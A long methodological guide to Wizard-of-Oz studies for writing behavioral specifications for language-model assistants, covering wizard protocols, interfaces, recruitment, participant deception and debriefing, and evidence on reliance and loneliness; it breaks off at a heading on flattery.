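At first, a human answered the workers' questions and tracked which assembly step they had reached. Later, software offered a list of common questions for the current step, and the human dealt only with what the list didn't cover. Computer vision took over most of the tracking, but it still had trouble with small or hidden parts, and the human corrected it. NexOz logs every such intervention, which gives the developers a running list of where each component fails. The human can also label gestures as workers make them, producing training data for a future gesture recognizer.

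This is close to what Thill wants from the method, since the human is supposed to do less of the work over time. However, Menten and colleagues report no results from users, so their paper shows that the arrangement is workable but not that it leads to a better assistant.

Applying this approach to a language model takes care because one model may interpret the request, choose a response and write it all at once. The team has to separate these tasks itself, much as Gmeiner and colleagues separated interpretation from writing. For the toy kitchen, a human could decide when to speak while a model writes the sentence. Once the team has rules for the timing, it can hand that decision to a model too and count how often the human still has to step in.

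### When a hidden human is worth the cost

A hidden human is worth the expense when the team wants to study behavior that current models can't produce. It is also worth it when a model could produce something acceptable, but starting from that model would lead the team to adjust what it already does without considering alternatives. In most other cases a prompted prototype is the stronger test, because participants experience a real model's speed, fluency and mistakes, and the team has to assume less about how the hidden human's abilities differ from the model's.

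In practice, a team could decide as follows:

1. Use interviews and any existing logs to choose the situations to study.
2. Spend a day or two trying to get the desired behavior from a current model with written instructions. If it fails, and there is a specific reason to think that training will succeed, use a hidden human.
3. If it works, ask whether the open question concerns something the model already does by habit, such as how often it interrupts or how much it explains. If so, run some sessions with a hidden human first, preferably before the team has grown used to the model.
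4. Otherwise, test a prompted prototype with real participants. Have a human approve its messages if a bad one could do harm.

A good objection to this advice is that the behavior that most justifies a hidden human is also the behavior training is least likely to produce. If no current model can tell when a tired parent wants help, a well-written rule may not teach one to. The team would then have an excellent specification for a product it can't build, which is Thill's complaint about social robots. This is why the second step requires a specific reason. A model's lack of access to the camera would be one, since the team can fix that. A general hope that models will improve is a weaker reason, although they improve so quickly that a behavior may become possible while the team is still building the wizard's software.

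Human wizards can also anchor a design. The assistant can easily end up with one wizard's manners, and a wizard who uses chatbots every day may imitate them without meaning to. Using several wizards would help but would cost several times as much.

Prompted prototypes have a related weakness, because the team may test a different model from the one it eventually trains. Gmeiner and colleagues list frequent model updates among the difficulties of designing with AI. A rule written to shorten one model's long answers could make the next model's answers too short.

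The advice also rests more on reasoning than on experiment, since none of these studies compared a human wizard with a prompted prototype by giving users of each the same tasks. A team with doubts could run a handful of sessions each way and have different people write rules from each set. If the rules largely agree, the team can run the remaining sessions with the prototype.

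## Setting up the study

A team that has decided to use a hidden human still has to choose the situations, write the wizard protocol, build the wizard's interface, rehearse, recruit, run the sessions and debrief participants. Much of the effort goes into avoiding a few well-known problems. Schlögl and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners (three professional voice-interface designers and 17 researchers) by phone for 17 to 30 minutes each. Nine named delay, more than named any other problem. Seven said it was difficult to hide the wizard, and seven said it was difficult to keep the wizard consistent. Only two mentioned simulating a system's errors, although deliberate errors matter more when the wizard plays a language model. The interviews predate such models, and the counts reflect only what people thought to mention, but recent studies still have trouble with all three of the most common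 problems.

### Choosing the situations

The team can set tasks or let participants bring their own. In *A Wizard of Oz Data Collection Framework for Internet of Things Dialogues*, Gordon, Yanov and colleagues set tasks. Eighteen people typed commands to a simulated home assistant to complete 12 tasks, such as turning on a light, and the wizard stopped anyone who tried to move on too early. Each person used four of eight versions of the assistant, which differed in how chatty and explicit they were and in whether they misunderstood things. This gave 216 dialogues, 27 for each version, so the researchers could compare the versions fairly. Because the researchers chose the tasks, a study like this can't show whether people want to turn on a light by typing.

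Participants who bring their own tasks, as Kelley's did with their appointments, show more about what they would use the assistant for. But the wizard has to be ready for almost anything, every session is different, and the transcripts contain details of the participants' real business.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020) asked 21 people to instruct a robot vacuum cleaner in a chemistry laboratory. The researchers fixed five scenarios, such as cleaning one of three dirty areas or interrupting the robot while it worked, but let participants choose the area and the wording.

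For writing a behavioral specification, it makes sense to start with participants' own tasks and later add assigned tasks for important situations that few participants will bring. It is a poor use of a session to test a situation where the whole team already agrees on what the assistant should do.

### Writing the wizard protocol

Porcheron and colleagues wrote a protocol describing the purpose of the study and what the researcher and the wizard should do in each scenario. From this they made an outline script with the sorts of requests they expected and the replies to give. For example, if someone told the robot to clean without naming a place, it should ask "where should I clean?" They did not try to list every possible request, since nobody could search such a list during a session.

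Participants soon said things that weren't in the script. One told the robot to "move", which the team had not counted as a valid command. The wizard decided on the spot to accept it, wrote the decision on a sticky note, and accepted the word from everyone afterwards. The notes later went into a shared digital document. Recording decisions kept the wizard consistent from then on, but later participants used a slightly more capable system than earlier ones. A team should therefore date each decision. It should also record the reason, so that the note can serve as the first draft of a behavioral rule.

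The main choice is how much freedom to give the wizard. Free replies can show what a thoughtful person would do in an unforeseen situation, but they take longer to type and vary from session to session. One interviewed practitioner pointed out that when the wizard varies, the team can't tell which version of the system a participant's feedback refers to. Scripted replies are quick and uniform, but they only meet needs the team has already imagined. Many studies combine the two. The vacuum cleaner's wizard used sentences with gaps, such as "Ok, I will clean [zone] now", and filled in the participant's own word. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* used a researcher who followed guidelines for some of the agents and an outside expert from Autodesk who answered freely in separate sessions.

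For an assistant built on a language model, a better compromise may be to script the decisions and leave the wording free. The protocol then fixes when to speak, how much to explain and what to refuse, which are the things a specification has to settle anyway. A short invented protocol for the toy kitchen could look like this:

> 1. You can hear the parent and child and see the table. You know nothing else about them unless they mention it.
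> 2. Reply only when the parent presses the help button.
> 3. Send one English sentence of at most ten words that the parent can say aloud. It must be about something on the table.
> 4. Give the reason for a suggestion only if the parent asks, in at most two sentences.
> 5. The software holds each reply until four seconds after the button press. If you need longer, send "One moment."
> 6. If the parent asks for something unrelated to the game, answer only if you can do so in one sentence without looking anything up. Otherwise send "I can't help with that here."
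> 7. If the child may be hurt, stop the session and go into the room.
> 8. If no rule fits, do what seems most useful to the parent. Afterwards, write down the request, your reply and your reason, and decide the same way next time.

Rules 2 to 4 could go into the specification almost unchanged if the sessions support them. Rule 6 probably could not, because a model can answer far more unrelated questions than a wizard can. Rule 7 protects the participants, but a trained model can't go into the room, so the specification needs a separate rule for that emergency.

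### Building the wizard's interface

Miniota and colleagues tested how much the wizard's interface affects a conversation. Five novice wizards controlled a talking robot head, and each spoke with five participants. Each participant had three conversations with the robot, each about five minutes long, on ethical dilemmas such as whether to allow robot judges. The wizard used a different interface each time, which made 75 conversations in all.

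The most restricted interface gave the wizard silent video, an automatic transcript of the participant's speech and buttons for prepared replies. The second added live sound. With the third, the wizard wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke freely, and the robot reproduced the wizard's voice and facial expressions.

| Interface | Pause before the robot replied | Participant's speaking time | Speaker changes where the robot interrupted | Wizard's workload score |
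|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and transcript | 6.70 s | 93 s | 18% | 3.18 |
| Video and live sound | 2.69 s | 106 s | 14% | 3.09 |
| Virtual reality | 2.27 s | 123 s | 6% | 4.04 |

The first two rows are easier to compare because only the sound changed. Pauses were four seconds shorter when the wizard could hear the participant, so most of the delay came from waiting for the transcript and guessing when the person had finished, rather than from choosing a reply. The headset changed the voice, the wording and the face together, so it is unclear which of them made people talk more. Pauses with the headset were not significantly shorter than those with live sound.

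Participants spoke for about a third longer with the headset than with the transcript, although they had the same kinds of topics and the same five minutes. A team counting needs in these conversations might therefore have found more with one interface than with another. Participants also liked the robot best with the headset, but the wizards found the headset the most demanding interface. One wizard felt more comfortable when unable to hear the participants, though the robot interrupted participants most in that condition. The wizard's comfort is therefore a poor reason for choosing an interface.

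The wizard in the home-banking example saw every keystroke as the participant typed it and could start on a reply early. This is a drawback for a team that wants to imitate a chat model, which normally receives a message only after the user sends it. A wizard who can see half-written and deleted sentences knows more than the planned assistant will.

Prepared replies only save time if the wizard can find them. Schlögl and colleagues watched a researcher play an internet provider's adviser in 11 sessions. She had helped to design the experiment, but still had trouble finding the right reply, especially when she had to look at both the list of replies and the list of products. Filters that adjusted themselves to the conversation confused her, and she kept changing them by hand to regain control. Schlögl and colleagues' next version put each stage of the dialogue on its own tab, kept common replies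 always visible and let the wizard control the filters. *Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* (2026) describes an earlier robot study with an interface too cumbersome for one person. Even a trained wizard fell behind, particularly when the participant interrupted unexpectedly.

#### One wizard or several

Adding a second wizard helps when the job splits into separate tasks. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), one wizard drove a robot through a public place and moved its flag, while the other listened to passers-by and chose phrases for its screen. Tightly linked actions are harder to divide. Miniota and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one operator controlling both a robot's speech and its gestures got better results than two operators who shared the work. For a text assistant, one person could look up facts while another writes, but two people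 composing the same reply would probably just be slower.

Using different wizards in different sessions also shows which behavior comes from the protocol and which from one person's habits. In their statistical analysis, Miniota and colleagues accounted for differences between their five wizards. A team with a smaller budget could have a second wizard run a few sessions and compare the transcripts.

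#### Natural or fixed delay

With a natural delay, the wizard sends each reply as soon as it is ready. This keeps the average wait short, but harder questions take longer to answer, so the timing reflects what a human finds difficult. A fixed delay removes that clue and makes sessions comparable, but the team has to set it long enough for the wizard to meet it nearly every time, which may be much longer than the model will take.

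One practitioner suggested letting the software produce the delays and errors so the wizard could concentrate on one well-defined task. That seems right for short replies. For longer ones, participants need some signal that the system is working. The study of support agents for designers had a button that played a sound to show that the agent was "processing". In either case, the team should log the real preparation time, because it shows which situations the wizard found hard.

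### Training and piloting the wizard

The study's designer usually plays the wizard, and knows the replies best but also knows what result the team is hoping for. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of people who refuse free gifts from a robot, the main researcher was the only wizard and knew the hypotheses. He practiced in a pilot, followed the same detailed script with everyone, and discarded or annotated the data when he made a mistake. A script that strict suits an experiment with a clear hypothesis better than an exploratory study, where the team is also studying the wizard's judgment.

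An outsider serving as wizard has less reason to steer the results but needs much more practice. Miniota and colleagues chose wizards with performing experience, such as in theater or stand-up comedy, and gave them an hour to learn three interfaces and three topics. Some still had trouble remembering the points they were supposed to raise. Schlögl and colleagues expect subject experts to struggle as wizards too unless they get considerable training.

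Pilot sessions help the team find gaps in the protocol. In the vacuum-cleaner pilots, the robot lost track of its position if the wizard stopped it in the middle of the room. After that, the wizard always sent it back to its base instead. The robot paused for about half a minute before returning, so it appeared to have stopped. Participants also usually chose the nearest dirty area, so the wizard could select it before they spoke.

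Pilots also show whether the wizard is well hidden. *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023) describes a robot that researchers controlled from a computer in the same room. Pilot participants noticed that the robot moved when keys clicked, and playing random clicks to mask the real ones did not help. The researchers then made a silent rubber remote control that fitted in a pocket, and walked about looking busy or stared at their phones. None of the participants in the main study suspected them. An online text study avoids most of this problem because the participant never sees or hears the wizard.

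Schlögl and colleagues suggest giving wizards feedback on their response times and the range of replies they use, so they can judge when they have practiced enough. Researchers could also check consistency by giving the wizard a dozen messages from the pilots again a week later. If the new replies differ from the first set in ways the protocol was supposed to settle, the protocol needs more work before anyone recruits participants.

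### How many people to recruit

A study can miss users' needs, just as Kelley's 15 participants might have missed some phrases. If a need arises for a share *p* of users, the probability that it arises for at least one of *n* participants is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of users with the need | 5 participants | 20 participants | 60 participants | 300 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
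| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

Twenty participants are enough to see most common needs at least once, but they will probably miss any particular need that only one user in a hundred has. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance of seeing a need at least once takes about 3/*p* participants, where *p* is the share of users who have that need. That means 30 participants for a need that one user in ten has, and 3,000 for a need that one in a thousand has.

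These figures are optimistic. The formula assumes that the participants are a random sample of future users, which volunteers rarely are, and that everyone who has the need will show it during the session. If only half of them do, a need shared by 5 percent of users will appear in about 2.5 percent of sessions, and the chance of seeing it in 20 sessions falls from 64 to 40 percent. Seeing a need once may also not be enough to justify a rule, because the team can't tell it from one person's quirk. Even if everyone with the need shows it, the chance that a 5 percent need comes up with at least two of 20 participants is only 26 percent.

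If a need never appears in 20 sessions, the team has learned little about how rare it is. About 5 percent of 20-session studies would miss a need that 14 percent of users have.

Rules for rare but severe cases, such as the swallowed plastic pea, have to come from sources like first-aid guidance, accident records or people who handle such calls for a living, rather than from recruiting more participants. If an emergency affects one user in a thousand, there would be a thousand cases among an assistant's million users, but most likely none in a study with 300 participants. Once the team has a rule, it can stage the case as a set task, with a doll or just a written description, so that all 20 participants face it. Staging shows whether people understand the assistant's reply and act on it, though they will be calmer than in a real emergency.

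Targeted recruiting helps when a need is concentrated in one group. Suppose that 1 percent of all users have a certain need, but 10 percent of parents who speak little English do. With twenty participants from that group, the team has an 88 percent chance of seeing the need at least once, compared with 18 percent for a general sample of the same size. But the team can't use those sessions to estimate how common the need is overall.

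### What to tell participants beforehand

A study that hides the wizard deceives people about who is answering them. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) notes that robot studies have no standard practice for handling this deception. General research rules set some limits. University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) allows deception only if the study involves no more than minimal risk, has enough value to justify the deception, and could not work without it. It also prohibits deception about anything that would affect people's willingness to take part.

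The last condition is hard to meet because someone who would tell a machine about a debt or an illness might not have joined the study had they known a stranger would read it. The consent form can partly solve this by stating that researchers will see and record everything the participant writes. This is true, and it warns participants that people will read their messages but doesn't reveal who writes the replies. A team that lets participants bring their own tasks should also ask them to leave out other people's names and anything they would not want a researcher to read.

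US federal rules allow an option between full disclosure and silence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) exempts some brief and harmless studies of adults from the full requirements. If such a study involves deception, it is exempt only if participants agree beforehand to be unaware of or misled about its nature or purposes. Brown University recommends similar wording for many studies, telling participants that researchers will explain some parts only after the study ends.

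The exemption is limited to adults, so it would not cover the toy kitchen study. The federal rules also apply mainly to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, so a company that pays for its own product study may not be bound by them. In Sweden, where the requirements differ, Miniota and colleagues needed no ethical approval because they collected no sensitive personal data and did nothing physical to participants. A company without a review board would still do well to follow the Arizona conditions, if only because its participants may be its customers.

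#### The cost of telling them about the wizard

A team can also tell participants that a human is answering. Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this disclosure in *Questioning Wizard of Oz*. Twenty-nine adults played Connect 4 with advice from a robot that a human always controlled. At the start, the robot told 11 of them about the human, told nine that it was autonomous, and told the other nine nothing about how it was controlled.

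The three groups did not differ detectably in how much they liked or trusted the robot, or in how intelligent they found it. But when the robot later asked people to prove that they were human, those who had heard that it was autonomous put more effort into their answers than those who knew about the operator. The groups also showed borderline differences in how often they followed the robot's advice in the second and third rounds. With groups this small and so many comparisons, chance could account for some of the differences, and a real effect on trust could easily have gone unnoticed.

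Many people did not believe the robot when it said it had an operator. Of the 11 who were told this, only three later rated it as human-controlled, while three thought it was autonomous and five were unsure. A researcher who explains the setup in person might be more convincing than a robot, but the result suggests that a sentence at the start won't determine what people believe.

*The wizard and I* (2022), by van Straten and colleagues, is a larger study of 168 children aged seven to ten. Children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less autonomous and less humanlike, but they felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much. Both results differ from the listening-typewriter study by Murray's team, where people who knew about the human rated the system higher.

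Telling participants about the wizard therefore changes some results, and not always in the same direction. It probably does the most harm when the team wants to know how independent or capable the assistant seems, or how much people will explain to a machine. It may do little harm when the team only wants to see what help people ask for, but none of these studies tested that. Athabasca University's *Principle E* describes checking this by running a pilot with less deception than planned, then questioning the participants closely about what they believed. If the less deceptive version works, the team should use it. The team can also describe the whole study to people who will not take part and ask how they would feel about it.

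### Running a session

Porcheron and colleagues filmed their own sessions and recorded the wizard's screen, so the wizard's work can be followed second by second. In one session, a researcher stands beside the participant and explains the task, while the wizard sits in the same room with a laptop and a tablet, posing as an observer. The participant hesitates for nearly four seconds, then tells the robot to move forward and clean. The wizard has already selected the area in front of the robot. Over the next few seconds, the wizard opens a half-finished sentence, types "forward", sends it, turns to the tablet and taps the start button. The participant hears "ok, I will clean forward now" and sees the robot leave its base.

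In a later session, a participant told the robot to stop, and the wizard moved the pointer to the next planned reply, about returning to base. Before the wizard could send it, the participant announced, "I'm going to direct you to a new area to clean." No prepared reply fitted. The wizard thought the participant was about to steer the robot by hand, which the robot did not support, and chose "Sorry, I don't understand your request." According to the outline script, the wizard could have replied, "Where should I clean?" When the participant rephrased the request, the wizard asked that question.

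The wizard had about a second to choose between two reasonable interpretations, but someone who read only the transcript might conclude that the assistant should reject the first wording and accept the second. The team should therefore go through the log with the wizard right after each session, while the wizard still remembers it, and mark mistakes, guesses and deliberate choices.

Researchers also need a plan for equipment failures, since they can't talk openly with the wizard. When the robot got stuck, the researcher said aloud that it seemed to have a problem, and the wizard made the robot say, "I have a problem." The researcher then adjusted the robot and personally gave it a command, which signaled the wizard to start again without revealing that a person was controlling it.

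The wizard also needs to know what the participant is doing. The researcher whom Schlögl and colleagues observed often sent a second message because she thought something had gone wrong with the first, when the customer was still reading it. An indicator that shows when the participant is typing or ready to continue would prevent some of this, as would a protocol rule about how long to wait. One of the interviewed practitioners had lost data, so teams should also back up their logs during the session.

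### Debriefing participants and handling their data

The team should begin the debriefing with questions, before revealing anything. An open question about how the assistant worked shows whether the participant suspected a human, while a direct question may plant the idea. Miniota and colleagues asked directly whether a human could have controlled any of the systems, and 42 percent of participants picked the headset version. More than half of those participants mentioned its human voice, so their suspicion was well founded, but some of the others may have guessed only because they were asked.

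After that, the researcher explains what the wizard did and why the team hid it. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, reproduced by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, requires psychologists to explain deception as early as feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection. It also lets participants withdraw their data. Waiting until the study ends keeps early participants from warning later ones, but it leaves people with a false belief for weeks, and some become hard to reach. It is usually better to debrief participants immediately and ask them not to tell others about the deception.

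Another section of the code, reproduced in LibreTexts' *APA Code of Ethics*, requires the team to ask now for permission to use any voices or images it recorded without full consent because of the deception. The team should ask separately about training, because someone who is happy for researchers to study a conversation may not want a company to train a model on it. Removing a transcript from a folder is also far easier than removing its influence from a trained model.

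Researchers also need to tell participants what current systems can do. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* warns that people who leave with inflated expectations may lose trust in later robots that don't meet them. With a language model, expectations can be too high or too low. A parent from the toy kitchen might expect a real assistant to notice a frustrated child as well as the wizard did, or assume that it will be as slow as the wizard was.

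## Whether participants show what they need

Even when the wizard follows the protocol perfectly, the transcripts can be misleading if participants behave differently than they would with the finished assistant. They may have a special way of talking to machines, act out problems they don't have, or guess that a person is typing. Participants who do none of this may still ask for help that does them little good.

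### Talking to a supposed machine

Researchers usually hide the wizard because people talk differently to machines. In *Wizard of Oz Studies*, Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg (1993) point out that speakers adjust to their listeners from about the age of four, partly by changing how polite they are. A customer might ask a travel agent whether there happened to be any rooms left in May, but might not bother to be that polite to a database. They also argue that asking participants to imagine they are talking to a computer isn't enough, because people have little conscious control over some of the differences, such as how often they use pronouns.

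*Features of naive callers' dialogues* (MacDermid, 1993) found that callers to a simulated telephone service adapted their speech to what they presumed it could handle. But machines and people also answer differently, so simply comparing how callers talk to each can't show how much of the change comes from callers' beliefs alone about what they are talking to.

In *User representations of computer systems in human-computer speech interaction* (Amalberti, Carbonell and Falzon, 1993), twelve people asked a remote "travel agent" about flights in three weekly sessions. The same experimenter answered everyone, but the researchers told half the participants that the agent was a computer and the other half that it was a person. The computer group simplified their language more and produced more utterances, but most features of language did not differ significantly. With six people in each group,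 the experiment could only have detected large differences.

Over the three weeks, participants who thought they had a human agent changed how they solved the travel problems. The computer group kept the same approach, perhaps because they saw less point in finding out what else a machine could do. For a team writing behavioral rules, losing that exploration would matter more than losing a few pronouns.

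Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, controlled the partner even more tightly by scripting every reply. In five experiments, participants and a partner presented as a person or a computer took turns naming pictures and picking out the ones the other had named. Participants tended to reuse the partner's words. Pickering, Branigan and colleagues (2010), in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, concluded that people do this even more with computers than with each other, partly to make sure they are understood. However, *In dialogue with an avatar* cites experiments in which people copied a humanlike computer less than they copied a human.

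When participants copy the wizard's words, the transcripts don't show which words they would have chosen themselves. If the wizard in the toy kitchen calls its suggestions "prompts" and parents start asking for prompts, the team hasn't learned what parents would call them.

#### People who are used to chatbots

Most of these experiments predate fluent chatbots. According to *Who Accommodates Whom?*, a fluent language model removes people's reason to adapt if they do so because they doubt the machine's abilities, but the habit could last if they adapt simply because their partner isn't human.

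People still write differently to chatbots than to humans, in at least some ways. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) at Amazon compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to chatbots built on language models. A language model scored the messages to human agents 14.5 percent higher for politeness and 5.3 percent higher for grammar, but no higher for informativeness, clarity or emotion. The agents and chatbots presumably behaved differently too, so customers' beliefs about whether they were writing to a person may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that these beliefs affect how customers phrase a problem more than what they tell the company about it.

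The difference seems to go further for personal matters. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, in effect ran a Wizard-of-Oz study in reverse. All 520 participants discussed a decision they faced with a language model, but the researchers told one group that the model was another participant and added humanlike delays. People who knew they were talking to an AI asked for a judgment, a decision or something similar in 20.0 percent of their messages, compared with 11.1 percent in the other group.

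The model had different instructions when it played a person, so its replies could explain some of the gap. Cheng and colleagues therefore also looked at each participant's second message, sent after only one reply, and the gap was still 16.9 percent to 7.9 percent. A participant who suspects a human wizard may ask for fewer decisions than the assistant's real users will, which would leave the team with too few examples of the requests that most need a rule.

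Very short messages are one sign that participants have an old-fashioned machine in mind. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), search engines trained people to write tersely, while chatbots train them to write at length. Another sign is that requests become simpler after an early failure. In *Spontaneous Interactions with a Virtually Embodied Intelligent Assistant in Minecraft*, Allison, Luger and Hofmann (2017) watched 18 pupils play with "help_bot", a character that a researcher controlled from another room. Most of the pupils who typed to it tried one or two complicated requests, such as "build a house", and went back to simple ones when these failed.

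The team can reduce the problem by telling participants that the assistant understands ordinary language about as well as the chatbots they know, and by making sure their first few requests succeed. The team can also compare the transcripts with any logs it has from an existing chatbot. If people give the chatbot three sentences of background but give the wizard four words, the sessions are probably missing information that the real assistant would receive.

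### Acting out someone else's problem

In psychology, ecological validity is the degree to which a finding carries over to naturally occurring situations. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* describes an ideal procedure in which researchers find people who would benefit from a system, let them do the real task with a wizard, train a model on the conversations, and have the same kind of people judge the result. Few of the datasets it discusses were built by anything close to this procedure.

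Researchers collected more than 750,000 questions about images, partly with blind users in mind. The questions came from sighted crowdworkers who were told to stump a "smart robot". Another project later collected questions from blind people about their own photographs. These questions were often conversational or incomplete, and nearly always began with "what". About 21 percent required the system to read text, and many could not be answered because the photo was too poor. Rules based on the crowdworkers' questions would probably have covered trick questions thoroughly but left out problems such as a blurred label on a medicine bottle.

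Written task descriptions also influence how participants word their requests. In one well-known collection of simulated restaurant and hotel bookings, a participant typed "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", which closely follows the instructions. Most people would have asked for a Chinese restaurant. The instructions also said what to accept if the first choice was unavailable, so no search took more than two attempts. Brøseth suspects a similar effect behind an earlier claim that callers to spoken information services give their details in a uniform order, since that order may have come from the researchers' task sheets.

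Rewording the sheet won't make participants' goals realistic. Dahlbäck and colleagues give the example of a participant who pretends to book a holiday in Greece. She probably uses pronouns as she normally would, but she may not compare hotels as carefully as a real customer, because her real goal is to finish the session. Dahlbäck and colleagues therefore thought role play was acceptable for studying language but risky for studying goals. This is a problem for anyone writing a behavioral specification, which depends much more on goals than on language.

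They also had to give up on simulating a tax adviser. People did not want to discuss their own tax planning in an experiment, and an invented tax profile took too long to learn. The same difficulty is likely with debt, illness or divorce, where bad advice does the most damage.

The customer-service study by Labat and colleagues shows how acted roles could lead a designer to a doubtful rule, that the assistant should explain and not apologize. Explanations and requests for information often led to neutral or grateful replies, whereas apologies and expressions of empathy often left participants annoyed or angry. But nobody in the study had actually missed a flight, so an apology for an imaginary delay had little to make up for. Some chats were also meant to end badly, so an apology may have failed because of what came after it. Most of the participants' messages were emotionally neutral, which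 isn't necessarily a sign of poor acting, since Labat and colleagues note that real service conversations are mostly neutral too.

Participants are probably acting if they repeat phrases from the task sheet, accept the first answer that meets its conditions, and never change their minds. The best remedy is to have them discuss real problems within a set range of topics. In their 520-person experiment, Cheng and colleagues offered a list of topics, and each participant then discussed a decision of their own. Where that isn't possible, a small real consequence helps. For example, participants who will receive the book they choose have a reason to reject a bad recommendation.

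Requiring participants to use the assistant is also artificial. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), an experiment whose title states its main finding, asked people whether they wanted to talk to an AI or a person, then gave many of them the other one. Of the 457 people in the final sample, 88 had chosen a person and got an AI. Some participants in a Wizard-of-Oz study will also be people who wouldn't have chosen an AI, and their complaints may be a poor guide to what willing users need. The team should ask participants beforehand whether they would have used such an assistant, and read the transcripts of those who said yes separately from the rest.

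### Suspicion and the wish to please

*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* doubted in 2020 that a wizard's slow replies could still pass for a machine's. Evidence from shortly before then and since is mixed. Allison and colleagues asked their pupils after each task how playing with help_bot compared with playing with another human, yet none voiced a suspicion that help_bot was human before the debriefing. But *Personally speaking*, a study of what people reveal about themselves to a conversational assistant, counted only 13 of its 27 participants as naive about the wizard.

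The two studies differ in many ways, including the participants' ages, but one likely reason for the gap is that help_bot hardly spoke. It mostly copied the player and sent a question mark when it didn't understand an instruction. A wizard who has to hold a conversation about someone's life has many more chances to sound human.

*Personally speaking* would have lost more than half its participants if it had excluded everyone who suspected a human, and those who remained might have been unusual, for instance in knowing little about chatbots. The researchers instead compared three sets of dialogue: all of it, only the dialogue from participants who didn't suspect a human, and everyone's first session, when suspicion was least likely. A team writing rules could do the same to check whether any rule depends on the suspicious participants. It should also ask people *when* they became suspicious,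 since someone who did so in the last five minutes may have behaved normally until then.

Participants who fully believe they are using a machine may still try to help the researchers. Psychologists call it a demand effect when people work out what the researchers hope to see and provide it. Someone invited to try a new assistant will tend to use it and find something nice to say about it.

It is therefore a warning sign when everybody uses and praises an assistant, including people who gain nothing from it. Allison and colleagues told the pupils they could try to teach help_bot, but never that they had to. One pupil ignored it throughout and several barely used it. If the instructions had required everyone to give it three commands, that lack of interest would not have appeared in the data.

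A good comparison group also helps. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid people to give up AI assistants for two weeks. The comparison group gave them up for one day, partly so that both groups would have similar ideas about the study's purpose. The two-week group could still have felt more pressure to report a change, but less than if the comparison group had given up nothing. In the toy kitchen, every parent could get an assistant, and half would receive explanations automatically while the other half received them only on request. Parents who want to please would then praise both versions, and the difference between them would still be informative.

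### What people ask for and what serves them

A team that solves all these problems has an accurate record of what people ask for, but that may still differ from what they need. Two studies from late 2026 give an idea of the difference.

Cheng and colleagues collected 140,834 messages that 52 people had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. They used a language model to pick out the personal questions and sort them by what the person wanted from the AI. "What should my fitness goals be?" is a request for the AI to decide, while "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" is a request for help deciding. They made the same distinction for judging a situation, interpreting someone's behavior and writing a personal message.

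Before seeing the results, the participants ranked their uses of the AI from memory, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group, they ranked asking the AI to decide third, but it was the most common use in their messages. A given person's odds of asking for a verdict instead of help with a personal question rose by about 40 percent a year.

Thirty-five participants expressed surprise when they saw their own records. One wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" 23 said they used AI in general more than they would like, 25 said their use was about right, and 4 said it was less than they would like. For personal questions, 6 leaned toward an AI that tells them what to do, 22 leaned toward one that helps them reach their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal balance.

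These answers call for some caution. Only 52 of the 139 people who qualified finished, and they may have been more uneasy about their habits than the rest. The tool described the two kinds of request as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Cheng and colleagues chose plain wording to avoid taking sides, but the first description is unflattering, so some of the regret could be a demand effect. Nineteen people said they would ask for fewer verdicts, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

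Zhao and colleagues measured effects that users might never have connected with AI. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to the two-week or one-day break, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state, general well-being or hours worked.

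Most of these people had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company. In their written responses, some of the two-week group described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, where they would previously have asked the AI. Such responses were fairly rare, at 7.7 percent, but they suggest how a good AI answer to a practical question could leave someone a little lonelier by replacing a conversation with another person.

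The effect is small and rests on people's own ratings. In the one-day group, 74 percent completed the final survey, compared with 86 percent of the two-week group, though correcting for this changed the estimates little. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a similar result for a very different product. It followed 439 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and linked sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But only 37 percent of the original participants returned, and people who are already unhappy may be more likely to turn to such characters.

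#### Why a single session would miss both results

A single request for a decision can be reasonable. A tired person who asks an assistant to choose dinner has not lost any autonomy worth worrying about. The pattern that bothered participants in Cheng and colleagues' study appeared only when someone counted their messages over months or years, and most had not noticed it themselves. In a Wizard-of-Oz session, a person making the same request would look like a satisfied user who got what they wanted.

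The loneliness result depends on conversations with colleagues that did not take place, which a transcript can't show. To detect this, researchers have to compare people who have the assistant with people who don't, and follow both groups outside the session. A single comparison of two groups needs about 1,600 people in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues used fewer people by measuring the same ones repeatedly.

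People's habits also change as they get used to an assistant. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found in chat logs that people increasingly treated ChatGPT as a companion and told it more about themselves. Conversations in which the user followed up on a suggestion from the model quadrupled over the period. A first session with a wizard shows only how participants behave at the start of this process. The session may even begin to change what they want, since in the emotional-support experiment a conversation with an AI shifted people's preferences whether or not they had chosen it.

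#### Flattery

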